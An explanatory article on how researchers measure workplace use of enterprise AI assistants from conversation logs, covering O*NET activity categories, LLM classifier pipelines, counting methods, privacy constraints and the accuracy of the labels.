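# How enterprise AI assistants are used for knowledge work, measured from real conversations

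## What does it mean to measure AI use from real conversations?

An enterprise AI assistant is a chat assistant that an employer provides and administers for its staff. Employees type questions and instructions, as people do with ChatGPT at home, and a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) writes the replies. The company that runs the assistant keeps records of these conversations. Since early 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have sorted samples of such records by the kind of help people wanted and published the totals. Studies that sort recorded conversations, instead of asking people what they do, are called log studies. Most of the early ones used conversations from personal accounts, which mix work with homework, recipes and holiday plans. The newer ones use conversations from assistants that employers provide.

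### Assistants that an employer provides

Most of the evidence on workplace use comes from two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, such as Word and Outlook. *AI in the Enterprise*, by the Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), explains that it combines language models with the organisation's own files, emails and meeting transcripts, which it reaches through a service named Microsoft Graph. An employee can ask what the team agreed on Tuesday without pasting anything in. With a consumer assistant, used through a personal account, the user normally has to supply that material. The study covers Copilot Chat, the part of the product where employees hold conversations with the assistant, either in a separate window or in a side pane next to a document. It excludes functions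 that act directly on a document or an email thread, such as summaries in Outlook.

ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's equivalent. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a paid workspace that the customer organisation administers centrally. The paper's data exclude personal accounts, OpenAI's other subscription plans, and the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model.

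Whether the employer administers an AI assistant is a better test of whether it is an enterprise or consumer product than whether anyone pays for it. Many people pay for personal subscriptions, and Microsoft's sample of Copilot Chat includes both free and paid users. Employer administration also matters for measurement. OpenAI could attach job titles to some of the accounts it studied because the workspaces held them. People also use an employer's assistant mostly for work. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for consumer ChatGPT.

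### Messages, conversations and shares

A message is one thing that a user types to the assistant. A conversation is the whole exchange, including the assistant's replies; Microsoft's researchers sometimes call it a session. Researchers can't read millions of these themselves, so they use a classifier, a language model instructed to assign each message or conversation to a category. Some categories describe intent, meaning what the user wants from the assistant, such as looking something up or improving a text. Others describe the work activity that the conversation serves.

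Many log studies also label the user goal, which is the work the person is trying to do, separately from the AI action, which is the work the assistant does in reply. For example, when someone asks how to print on both sides of the page, the user goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI action is to train someone to use it.

Most results are message shares, meaning the percentage of all messages, or of all conversations, that fall in a category. Readers can easily mistake this for a percentage of people. Suppose that in one week, an analyst in an office of ten sends ninety messages about spreadsheets, and the other nine workers each send one message asking for a translation. Spreadsheets have a message share of 91%, but only one worker in ten used the assistant for them. User reach is the percentage of active users who use the assistant for something at least once in a week, and for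 translation in this office it is 90%. Chatterji and colleagues give both figures for ChatGPT Enterprise, and the two often differ a good deal. A category's message share can also fall while its number of messages grows, if other uses grow faster.

### O\*NET, a common list of work

To compare chat records with jobs, researchers need categories that apply to both. Nearly all use O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people in each occupation do at several levels of detail.

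O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists "Prepare, rewrite and edit copy to improve readability" among the tasks of the occupation Editors. This is a task statement, and the current release has 18,838 of them, each tied to an occupation. The same search also lists the detailed work activity "Edit written materials", which is not specific to editors. The current release has 2,087 of these activities. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey study, used 2,040 detailed work activities.

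The next level up is the intermediate work activity, or IWA. There are 332 IWAs, and the one here is "Edit written materials or documents". The IWAs are grouped into 37 generalized work activities, or GWAs, which fall into nine broad groups. In O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, every detailed activity belongs to exactly one IWA and every IWA to exactly one GWA, so counts at one level can be summed to get counts at the level above.

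O\*NET files editing under the generalized work activity (GWA) "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", in the broad group for reasoning and decision making, rather than under "Documenting/Recording Information", as one might expect. Counts and colleagues used O\*NET's own mapping, and editing was the largest single activity in their data, at about 22% of user goals. Much of what they count as "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" is therefore people improving the wording of a text rather than weighing options.

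Log studies tend to classify conversations by intermediate work activity (IWA) because task statements are tied to specific occupations, and the text of a conversation often gives no clue to the user's job. The resulting categories describe what happened in the chat, which can differ from the main purpose of the job. For example, David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer accounts, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the top category among educators was documenting and recording information, ahead of training and teaching.

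### Predicting, asking and recording

Before log studies, researchers already had other ways to find out what AI does at work. The most influential has been to predict it from what the technology can do. An exposure score estimates whether access to an AI system could cut the time a task takes by at least half, at equal quality. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 model to judge this for the tasks in O\*NET. They sorted each task into one of four classes: no exposure, direct exposure to a general-purpose system, exposure only with additional software, and exposure only with the ability to process images. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum all rely on frameworks of this type to describe which workers AI may affect.

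An occupation's exposure is an average of its task scores. A task scores 1 if it has direct exposure, 0 if it has none, and a weight δ if it needs further software or image processing. Eloundou and colleagues set δ at one half. Mouchel and colleagues weight the average by the estimated share of working time each task takes. Suppose workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time on directly exposed tasks, 40% on tasks that would need extra software, and 20% on tasks AI cannot speed up. The occupation's time-weighted exposure is 0.4 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.6. With δ at 0 it would be 0.4, and with δ at 1 it would be 0.8.

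The job and the technology are the same in all three numbers. Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the index with newer models and found that most of the gap between their labels and the 2023 ones lay in this middle class of tasks. The version they adjusted to observed use gives a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark when these tasks get a weight of one half, and a higher count when only direct exposure is included. They argue that no data can settle how much weight these tasks deserve. Enterprise assistants complicate the choice, because a company that has connected an assistant to its files and mail has already built some of the integration that the half weight discounts for.

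Exposure is also a weak guide to who uses AI today. Bick and colleagues compared several exposure scores with the use that workers report. The best score explained 53% of the variation in use across occupations and 44% across tasks. Based on exposure, 54% of receptionists and information clerks would be expected to use generative AI at work, but 8% report using it. For construction equipment operators, expected use is 20% and reported use is 61%. Some occupations had few respondents (the minimum for inclusion was 20), so the construction figure should be treated with some caution. Lower-than-expected use is a broader pattern in clerical jobs, including among tellers, medical secretaries and customer service staff. Bick and colleagues suggest confidentiality rules, standardised procedures and weak incentives as likely reasons.

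Their own study uses a survey that reaches about 5,000 US adults in each wave. Workers see the ten most important detailed activities for their occupation, then report which ones they do and which of those they regularly use AI for. This gives an adoption rate, which is the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it. A survey includes people who do not use AI, and researchers can ask them why. But respondents can report only the use they notice and remember, and they are unlikely to describe a week of messages.

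Logs, by contrast, record what people actually typed, in detail and in enormous numbers, without relying on memory. But they don't cover people who never opened the product or who used a competitor's instead. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that some firms they count as non-adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise may use another provider's assistant. A zero in the logs is therefore hard to interpret. When Mouchel and colleagues matched O\*NET tasks to a usage measure that Anthropic built from conversations with its Claude models, only 7.6% of the tasks had a score above zero. The rest might be tasks that AI cannot help with, that people have been slow to try it on, or that people do with some other tool.

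That measure also depends partly on the 2023 exposure benchmark. Anthropic's formula sets a task to zero if the benchmark rated it unexposed, however many people use Claude for it. Some of the agreement between exposure scores and that measure therefore comes from the formula itself.

### Why forecasters want usage data

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. Counts and colleagues cite published estimates that range between small but not trivial gains and productivity growth of three to five times its historical average. One reason the forecasts differ is that their inputs have mostly been assumptions. In their lecture slides *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) described the existing answers as starting from "if genAI has these capabilities, then ...".

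Bick and colleagues' 2026 paper has a small model that shows what is missing. The gain in aggregate productivity is the sum, over all tasks, of three numbers multiplied together:

gain = Σ (ω × a × g)

Here ω is the task's share of all work in the economy, a is its adoption rate, and g is how much more productive AI makes its users on that task. If a task is 2% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 25% more productive at it, the economy gains 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.2%. A forecast based only on capability, assuming everyone used the tool, would have put the gain at 0.5%.

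Surveys can estimate ω and a directly, but logs cannot, so a message share is not an adoption rate. Editing may account for 22% of what people want from Copilot Chat, whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the people who edit documents use it. Logs can show whether the person wanted a fact or a finished draft, whether the assistant completed the job, and how the mix shifts from week to week. Economists care about these details because, as Bick and colleagues note, tasks that a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value.

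It is unsettled whether logs alone can forecast anything. Counts and colleagues treat activities that are common in the workforce but rare in Copilot Chat as likely areas of growth. That follows only if use shifts toward the mix of work people do, which they state as an assumption. The receptionist example is a reason to doubt that assumption, because a gap caused by privacy rules may last for years.

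### From consumer logs to workplace logs

The large log studies of 2025 covered consumer products, and the workplace studies followed in 2026. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the sizes of the three main consumer studies.

| Published | Company | Product | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | Claude | About 1 million conversations |
| July 2025 | Microsoft | Bing Copilot | 200,000 conversations |
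| September 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, consumer accounts | About 1 million conversations |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | About 5.5 million conversations |
| July 2026 | Google | Gemini app, AI Mode in search, Gemini API | 15 million interactions |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | 8.7 million classified messages |

The Bing Copilot study *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matters beyond its size because Microsoft's researchers reused its method almost unchanged on workplace conversations a year later. Google sampled personal and business channels together and found that 86% of Gemini conversations were unrelated to work, according to Axios (*Google*, 2026).

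Microsoft's workplace study used about 5.3 million of its 5.5 million conversations for a single analysis of how intent changed between June and September 2025. Its figures on work activities are based on 105,000 conversations from one week in February 2026. OpenAI's workplace study used 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, each observed six months after it adopted the product, and included only organisations with usable job titles.

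Microsoft's researchers worked in what they call an "eyes-off" environment, which released only aggregate figures, and no researcher on the OpenAI study read individual customer messages. In both studies, the percentages describing what people used the assistants for are therefore based on labels that a language model assigned to the conversations.

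## How is a workplace conversation turned into a category?

In an invented example, a finance employee pastes a draft quarterly report into the company's assistant and sends nine messages asking for wording changes. The tenth asks whether the revenue figures in the text match those in the table. Most readers would call this an editing conversation with a small check at the end. Researchers studying logs need a judgement like this for hundreds of thousands of conversations that they may not read. Their results depend on the categories they give the classifier and on whether they count messages or conversations.

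Counts and colleagues at Microsoft classified Copilot Chat conversations with two separate pipelines, one for intent and one for O\*NET work activities. The intent sample contains 175,274 messages from 16 to 22 February 2026, and the work activity sample contains 105,000 conversations from almost the same week. OpenAI's researchers used a single classifier, which gives every message one label from its own list.

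### Where the list of intents came from

The researchers took their list of work activities from O\*NET, but they had to build their own list of intents by merging two sets of candidate categories. Product managers supplied one set, which kept the list relevant to Microsoft 365. A language model did most of the work of deriving the other set from public chatbot conversations.

The conversations came from *WildChat* (2024), which offered people online free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their transcripts anonymously. The corpus holds 1 million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. Its users were members of the public, so it is not a sample of office work.

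The method for finding categories, TnT-LLM, also came from Microsoft. Researchers who wanted categories for a large body of text used to have two main options. Experts could write the list by hand, which is slow and must be redone for each new use. Or software could group similar texts into clusters, and someone then had to work out what each cluster was about, which critics have likened to reading tea leaves. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) gave both jobs to a language model.

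The model builds the list of categories from a modest sample of conversations, large enough to be varied. It first summarises each conversation in about 20 words, focusing on what the researchers want to categorise. For categories of intent, for example, the summary has to capture what the user wanted. The model then reads the summaries in equal batches. From the first batch it drafts the list, giving each category a name and a brief description. With each later batch it tries the current list on the new summaries, notes what fits badly, and revises the list. After a set number of rounds, it does a final check of the list's format and quality. Researchers can get a finer second level by rerunning the procedure on the conversations inside each category.

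Wan and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. In that procedure a program measures its error on a small batch of data and adjusts its parameters to reduce it:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the error

Here η sets the size of each step. In TnT-LLM, the category names and descriptions correspond to the parameters, and the model's written criticism corresponds to the gradient. The comparison is loose because TnT-LLM doesn't compute a gradient, but it explains why the method uses batches. Each batch is another chance to find conversations that the list of categories doesn't cover.

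In a later phase of the full method, the model labels a larger sample and researchers train a lightweight classifier on those labels. The workplace study used only the category-building phase, and a language model labelled the Copilot Chat messages directly.

The merged list has broad intents, such as "Information Inquiry", "Content Refinement", "Programming Assistance" and "Meeting Management", each containing narrower ones. "Meeting Management" probably came from the product managers, since it seems unlikely to have emerged from conversations with a free public chatbot.

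Counts and colleagues then wrote instructions for the classifier, again using WildChat. They kept adding examples of right and wrong classifications to the instructions for as long as accuracy rose on one set of WildChat conversations without falling on another. WildChat was a reasonable choice because they were not allowed to read the workplace conversations. But it consists of people's chats with a free bot, and may contain nothing like "update this for the steering committee."

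### One message per conversation

To assign intent labels, the pipeline picks one user message at random from each conversation. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels that message after reading three other user messages from the same conversation as context. Counts and colleagues give the example of "give me 10 more", which is meaningless without context. Picking at random avoids always using the opening message, which may well differ from the follow-ups.

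The model labels each conversation in two passes, choosing a broad intent and then a narrower one within it. If the broad intent is wrong, the narrow one may be wrong too, because the right narrow intent may belong to a different broad one.

In the finance example, the picked message is a wording request nine times out of ten, and the model should choose "Content Refinement". One time in ten it is the revenue check, and the model labels the whole conversation as analysis or perhaps information lookup. These chance differences average out over 175,274 messages, so the totals are fine. But because each conversation gets only one label, the labels cannot show how often people combine different uses in one conversation.

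### Matching a conversation to work activities

The work activity pipeline, adapted from the one Tomlinson and colleagues built for Bing Copilot, takes the entire conversation as input, including the assistant's replies, and can assign it several labels. It labels the user goal and the AI action separately, which matters because the two sets of activities did not overlap at all in 40% of the Bing conversations.

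Tomlinson and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell when they asked it about more than 20 of the 332 IWAs at once, so the pipeline ranks the activities before it judges them. A language model first describes the user's goal in the style of an O\*NET activity. For the finance example, it might write "Revise written reports". It then rewords this description four times, and describes and rewords what the assistant did in the same way.

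The ranking uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model produces for a piece of text, and its training makes texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as a direction in space, the angle between two lists measures how close the texts are. The usual formula is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths when they are drawn as arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "Revise written reports" is at (4, 3), "Edit written materials or documents" at (3, 4) and "Assemble products or work aids" at (−3, 4). All three arrows have length 5. The similarity of revising reports to editing is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to assembling products is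 (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, so editing ranks near the top and assembly near the bottom. The pipeline averages the similarity over all five wordings, so one odd choice of word has less effect.

Embeddings rank the activities, and a language model then decides whether each one fits the conversation, taking 20 at a time and answering yes or no for each. Before each answer, it must write one sentence on what the activity means in O\*NET and who does it, and another on whether the conversation fits. The instructions require direct evidence that the user is personally trying to do the activity. For example, a user who asks for technical support counts as resolving a computer problem, not as providing support. If the assistant corrects the spelling in a research paper, its activity counts as editing, even if the user's larger aim is to write the paper.

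Tomlinson and colleagues had planned to put only the highest-ranked activities through this step, but for completeness they included all 332, which takes 17 rounds for each side of the conversation. Counts and colleagues kept only the 20 most likely activities, "for performance reasons", and used GPT-4.1-mini instead of the larger GPT-4o used in the Bing study.

They call the cut a minor departure, and for most conversations it probably is, since true matches are much more common near the top of the ranking. But it could cause an error in the finance conversation. The Bing study's instructions ask for one description of the user's main goal, which here is editing. The ranking therefore favours activities that resemble editing, and "Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data" might come 30th. If the model receives only the top 20 activities instead of all 332, it never assesses that one, and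 the data check goes unrecorded.

### Splitting a conversation between activities

Each conversation counts once in total, however many activities it matches. If it matches k activities, each of them gets 1/k. An activity's share is the sum of its fractions divided by the sum of everyone's:

share of activity j = (sum of 1/k over conversations that match j) / (sum of all fractions)

If each conversation's weight were not split among the activities it matched, a conversation that matched five activities would count five times as much as one that matched a single activity. This would distort the results for the assistant's side more than those for user goals, because Counts and colleagues found 3.26 activities per conversation on the assistant's side and 1.68 among user goals.

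Counts and colleagues then dropped any activity with a share below 0.05%, the equivalent of roughly 35 to 50 whole conversations in the main sample. The threshold came from the Bing study, where Tomlinson and colleagues chose it because it left the fewest occupations with either none or all of their activities covered, which makes occupations easier to compare. Counts and colleagues use it to guard against false detections. That is a sensible concern with 332 activities and a sample this large, because even a classifier that is seldom wrong will put a few conversations into activities that nobody was doing.

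When Tomlinson and colleagues varied the floor, the ranking of occupations barely changed, but the absolute figures changed greatly. The share of American workers with half of their work among the activities in the Bing conversations went from almost none with a floor of 1% to nearly all with a floor of 0.01%.

In the main workplace sample, 169 of the 332 activities met the 0.05% floor. The fractions of conversations assigned to them add up to 70,068 for user goals and 86,361 for AI actions. If every conversation had matched only activities above the floor, both sums would equal the number of conversations. The study gives that number as 105,000, although its stated dates cover eight days at 15,000 conversations a day, which would make it 120,000. So the equivalent of a third or more of the conversations is missing from the user-goal figures. Rare activities under the floor explain only part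 of this loss, because even 332 activities below 0.05% each would come to less than 17% of the total. The rest are presumably conversations in which the classifier found no work activity on the user's side. The user-goal percentages that Counts and colleagues report are therefore shares of the work that the classifier recognised.

### Did it work, and how much of the job was it?

Two more labels, both taken from the Bing study, are meant to capture whether the assistant was useful, since an activity's share shows only how often it comes up.

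To assign the completion label, a model reads the conversation, summarises the user's task and chooses "not complete", "partially complete" or "complete". An activity's completion rate is the percentage of its conversations labelled "complete", so a half-finished task counts the same as a failure. Tomlinson and colleagues also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from Bing users, but they preferred the model's labels for scoring because some kinds of users and tasks may produce more clicks than others. However, the labels are based only on the transcript. If an employee accepts a polished paragraph, then finds an error an hour later and throws it away, the task is still recorded as complete.

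Scope measures how much of a work activity the assistant could handle, on a scale from none through minimal, limited, moderate and significant to complete. The model estimates the fraction of all work under that activity, across every occupation, that the assistant could help with if it had only the ability it showed in this one conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues contrast editing a report, which covers a large part of "Edit written materials or documents", with asking what a mitochondrion is, which covers very little of biological research. Scope is therefore partly a guess about other people's jobs, because the estimate depends on the model's general knowledge of occupations as well as on the conversation.

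Counts and colleagues give two cut-offs for turning this scale into a percentage. In their text, they count conversations rated significant or higher, but the definition under their formula also includes those rated moderate, as the Bing study did. If 30 conversations out of 100 are rated moderate, 20 significant and 5 complete, the scope score is 25% under the first rule and 55% under the second. They probably used the second, since they describe their measures as identical to the earlier ones. Completion and scope both go into the AI applicability score, which researchers use to compare occupations.

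### OpenAI's labels for messages and job titles

Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier that assigns each ChatGPT turn to exactly one category on a two-level list. They list 60 narrow categories under broad headings such as writing and communication, information, coding, and analysis and calculations. They call it a taxonomy of work tasks, but it includes beauty, spirituality, recipes, homework and role play, so it looks more like a list of everything people do with ChatGPT.

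OpenAI's categories divide writing by the kind of text, such as documentation and technical writing, sales and marketing, or translation, whereas Microsoft's intents separate improving a text from producing a new one. The nine wording requests in the finance example would probably all count as documentation and technical writing, and so would a request to write the report from scratch. The ChatGPT Enterprise figures therefore don't show how much editing people do. The tenth message could plausibly go under data analysis or under financial and tax advice, but the classifier assigns only one category.

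The task figures cover only organisations that adopted the product between about May and September 2025. The study observes each organisation in its 26th week on the product, and that week had to fall between 30 October 2025, when the message labels begin, and March 2026, when the data end. This leaves 973 of the 1,764 organisations for which the researchers had industries and usable job titles.

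To connect tasks with jobs, Chatterji and colleagues cleaned the job titles from customers' workspaces and gave each one to another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, telling it to use no other information about the person. The model returns a likely department, a seniority level, a judgement on whether the person manages people, and a job title class such as analyst, legal role or product role.

A job title doesn't always show what field someone works in or whether they manage people. The model classifies a "Senior associate" as a senior individual contributor who probably manages nobody. But a senior associate may work in law, consulting or banking, so the job title class is "Generic Rank / Seniority Only". In their charts, the researchers group that class under "Other / unknown" with contractors and people whose titles are missing or garbled. "Senior product manager" has a clear class, but the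 model marks its management status as ambiguous because many product managers have no staff. The titles also date from a single moment, so messages someone sent before a promotion can be counted under the wrong rank.

On a smaller scale, Microsoft similarly used a language model to sort users' job titles into 20 occupational groups, such as "Legal & Compliance" and "Supply Chain & Logistics". Counts and colleagues broke down the intent figures by these groups.

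### Counting by message and by conversation

The finance conversation contains nine editing messages and one data-checking message, so counting by message gives editing nine times the weight of checking. Microsoft's 1/k rule counts by conversation and gives each activity half, provided the classifier detects both and nothing else.

Suppose a colleague opens a separate conversation and sends one message asking the assistant to check figures in a spreadsheet. The table shows the result each method gives for the finance conversation alone and for the two conversations together.

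| Method | Finance conversation (editing : checking) | Both conversations, editing | Both conversations, checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message counts (ChatGPT Enterprise) | 9 : 1 | 82% | 18% |
| One random message per conversation, on average (Copilot Chat intent) | 0.9 : 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| Each conversation split between its activities (Copilot Chat work activities) | 0.5 : 0.5 | 25% | 75% |

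For the same eleven messages, editing is the main use by one method and a minority use by another. User reach, which counts people, would be 50% for editing and 100% for checking.

None of these methods is the one correct way to measure what people use an assistant for. Counting messages gives more weight to work that goes back and forth, such as redrafting. Splitting conversations gives one quick question as much weight as nine rounds of rewriting. The intent method falls in between because it gives each conversation equal weight but only one category, even when its messages could fit several. When a percentage for Copilot Chat differs from one for ChatGPT Enterprise, some of the gap may come from the counting method rather than from what employees did.

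### What the privacy rules keep out

People disclose a lot of identifying detail about themselves and others to chatbots, even in WildChat, where they had agreed to the collection of their transcripts. At work they may also disclose client names and unpublished accounts, so the customers of both companies have reason to object to anyone reading this information.

The Microsoft study analysed conversations in an eyes-off environment, where nobody could open a raw conversation. Privacy and compliance reviewers had to approve every figure before it left that environment. Each figure had to be based on at least 5 users from 5 customer organisations, though most were based on far more. A use found at only four companies therefore can't appear as a separate figure, however heavily their staff rely on it.

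Counts and colleagues also excluded conversations that Microsoft has to isolate within its EU Data Boundary, so their sample is global but probably underrepresents Europe. They left out everything from educational institutions too, which usefully keeps coursework out of the data on office work. OpenAI's study reports no such exclusion. In its full set of job titles, which is wider than the samples it analyses, "Student" is the most common title among people whom the model classed as likely individual contributors, at 6.7%.

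OpenAI's researchers applied a similar minimum to job titles, printing a title only if it occurred in at least two outside organisations or among OpenAI's own staff. They printed no examples of titles that the model labelled unknown or malformed, because the most common ones often contained sensitive or identifying information.

These rules also make errors hard to trace. For the Bing study, three of the researchers could read 195 conversations, with personal details removed, and compare their labels with the model's. The workplace study relies on that check because nobody is allowed to open a Copilot Chat conversation to find out why the classifier mislabeled it.

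## How accurate are the labels, and who can check them?

Microsoft's workplace study relies on a label check done only on Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot. Trust in the study's figures therefore depends on how accurate the labels were there and whether that accuracy carries over to workplace conversations.

### The test on Bing conversations

Three of the study's authors labeled the 195 Bing conversations themselves because the material was too sensitive for outside annotators. For each conversation, they independently picked all the activities that applied from 20 candidates for the user goal and 20 for the AI action. Each set of 20 contained the ten activities that the embeddings ranked highest and ten drawn at random from the next 90. Tomlinson and colleagues tuned the pipeline on 95 of the conversations and did not use the other 100 until all the full-scale runs had finished.

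They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because very few activities fit any one conversation. Suppose two people each judge 1,000 pairings of a conversation with an activity. Each finds 50 matches, but only 25 are the same, so each rejects half of the other's matches. They still agree on 950 of the 1,000 pairings, or 95%. Two people marking 5% of pairings at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47.

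On the 100 test conversations, kappa between pairs of human readers ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and averaged about 0.51. Between the pipeline and each reader, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 and averaged about 0.40. Raw agreement was well over 90% throughout. By kappa, the pipeline agreed with the readers somewhat less than they agreed with each other, and their own agreement was only moderate. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, since a reader can often argue well both for and against a match. This is plausible. For example, O\*NET has separate activities for editing documents and preparing instructional materials, and someone rewriting a how-to guide could be doing either.

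The scope labels did worse. On the six-step scale, two human readers differed by an average of 0.94 steps for user goals and 1.05 for AI actions. The model and a human reader differed by 1.06 and 1.23, respectively. Random ratings would differ by 1.94. Counts and colleagues give two thresholds for the scope score, moderate and significant, that are one step apart, so an ordinary disagreement between readers can move a conversation across either threshold.

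The Bing study compared the model's completion labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Activities with higher completion rates tended to have a higher share of thumbs up, with a correlation above 0.75. This is decent support for ranking activities by completion rate, but weaker support for the label on any one conversation, because random errors cancel out in averages over many conversations.

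Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested the completion labels on single conversations and got a much poorer result. Both labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other on 62% (kappa 0.25), while one agreed with the model on 52% (kappa 0.29) and the other on 39% (kappa 0.12). The sample had equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three labels, which overrepresents failures. When they reweighted the results to match the whole corpus, the estimated agreement with the model rose to 72% and 81%.

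Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that, apart from simple errors, the classifier mostly responded to how concrete the task was. For example, a conversation consisting of "Hi" has no task to complete. Differences in completion rates between office activities may therefore partly reflect how well defined each activity is.

### Classifiers with less published evidence

Counts and colleagues do not report the accuracy of Microsoft's intent classifier, which produced the best-known figures in the workplace study. They used the WildChat conversations that they call the test set to help decide which instructions to keep, so the set was not a fully independent test.

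Comparing two estimates of editing provides one partial cross-check of the labels. The intent classifier labels almost a quarter of messages as editing, and the separate work-activity pipeline labels 22% of user goals as editing. But GPT-4.1-mini made the final decision in both, so if it tends to mistake other requests for editing, both figures are too high.

OpenAI's workplace study provides even less evidence that its labels are accurate. Chatterji and colleagues write that OpenAI evaluated the task classifier against an internal benchmark of conversations labelled by people and by models, but they give no score. To the extent that models supplied the reference labels, a good score would partly measure agreement between models.

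For job titles, they offer "some validation" by listing the five most common titles in each class. Most of the classifications are sensible, but some are wrong. The model puts "Assistant professor" at the same seniority level as students and interns. It classifies "CRA" (probably a clinical research associate) as a healthcare role, but "Senior CRA" and "Principal CRA" as research roles, so a promotion can change the profession a person is assigned. A list of common titles can reveal errors like these but not how frequent they are.

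One of the paper's main findings, that early-career workers send more messages than senior colleagues, depends on the seniority labels. The early-career group combines students, trainees and interns with entry-level staff. The title "Student" alone makes up 61% of the student, trainee and intern level in OpenAI's full set of titles. If universities are well represented in the sample behind the finding, some of the heavy use may be coursework.

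OpenAI's earlier study of personal accounts, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is more open. It prints most of its classifier instructions and tests them on public conversations. In a blog post with the same title, Thoughtful Technologist says the test used 149 WildChat conversations, calls this a tiny sample for a study of millions of messages, and says the human annotators often disagreed.

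The precision of an accuracy test depends on the number of hand-labelled conversations and hardly at all on the size of the full dataset. With 149 such conversations, a measured accuracy of 90% means a true accuracy of roughly 85% to 95%, which is good enough for many purposes. But a category that makes up 1% of conversations would appear only once or twice among them, so the test provides almost no evidence of how accurately rare uses are labelled.

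### Do consumer tests carry over to offices?

Some labels, such as whether a request is for work, are probably easier to assign to conversations with an employer's assistant than to consumer chats. Tomlinson and colleagues note that a request for a recipe may come from a chef planning a menu or from someone cooking dinner at home, and a consumer chat often doesn't show which.

The Bing test used English conversations from users in the United States only, while the Copilot Chat sample is global. Office messages are also harder to label because they rely on files, projects and abbreviations that only colleagues understand. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, gives some idea of how much accuracy can vary by population. Its classifier for work, coursework and personal use agreed with hand labels 88% of the time overall, ranging from 84% in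 Nigeria to 94% in India. The test excluded ambiguous cases, so accuracy on all conversations is probably lower.

The pipeline also changed between the two Microsoft studies. The workplace version uses a smaller language model and a smaller embedding model, and it limits each question to 20 activities. That limit came from tests with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1-mini might start to get worse with fewer activities. My guess is that these changes don't overturn the broad ranking of activities, but the kappa of 0.40 was measured on the old pipeline, and there is no equivalent figure for the new one.

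Labels on workplace logs can be tested. For *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of incentives for AI adoption, three annotators sorted 1,000 logged queries as clearly work-related, weakly work-related or personal, using the same information about the user's job that the classifier had. Kappa was 0.87 among the annotators and 0.82 between the classifier and their majority label. Agreement was far higher than in the Bing test, but choosing among three broad classes is much easier than choosing among 332 activities.

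### How labelling errors change a share

Even a good classifier can badly misreport a rare category. If p is the true share of a category, h the proportion of true cases the classifier finds, and f the proportion of everything else that it wrongly adds, then:

reported share = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 1% of messages are about contracts. The classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly assigns 2% of all other messages to the category. The reported share is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.88%. That is nearly three times the truth, and more than two-thirds of the messages in the category don't belong there. The same error rates do little harm to a large category:

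| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 28.4% |

With these rates, categories below about 17% look bigger than they are and those above it look smaller. This makes use look more varied than it is, which is a reason for some caution about the "long tail" of activities in Counts and colleagues' results.

Classifying more messages doesn't reduce the error that wrong labels add to a share. With 175,274 messages, chance alone would move a share of 25% by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, but labelling errors can easily move it by ten times as much.

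The four-country study used a classifier to sort conversations into asking for information, asking the chatbot to do something, and "Expressing", which is neither. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that human readers called Expressing, but the readers agreed with only 35% of the Expressing labels it assigned. The correctly labelled conversations are therefore 35% of the reported total and 78% of the true total, so the true share is the reported share × 0.35 / 0.78, or a little under half of it. The study treats its own figure for Expressing as an upper bound. OpenAI's consumer study, which introduced these three categories, put Expressing at 11% of messages. If its classifier made errors at the same rates, the true figure would be about 5%, though nothing shows that it did.

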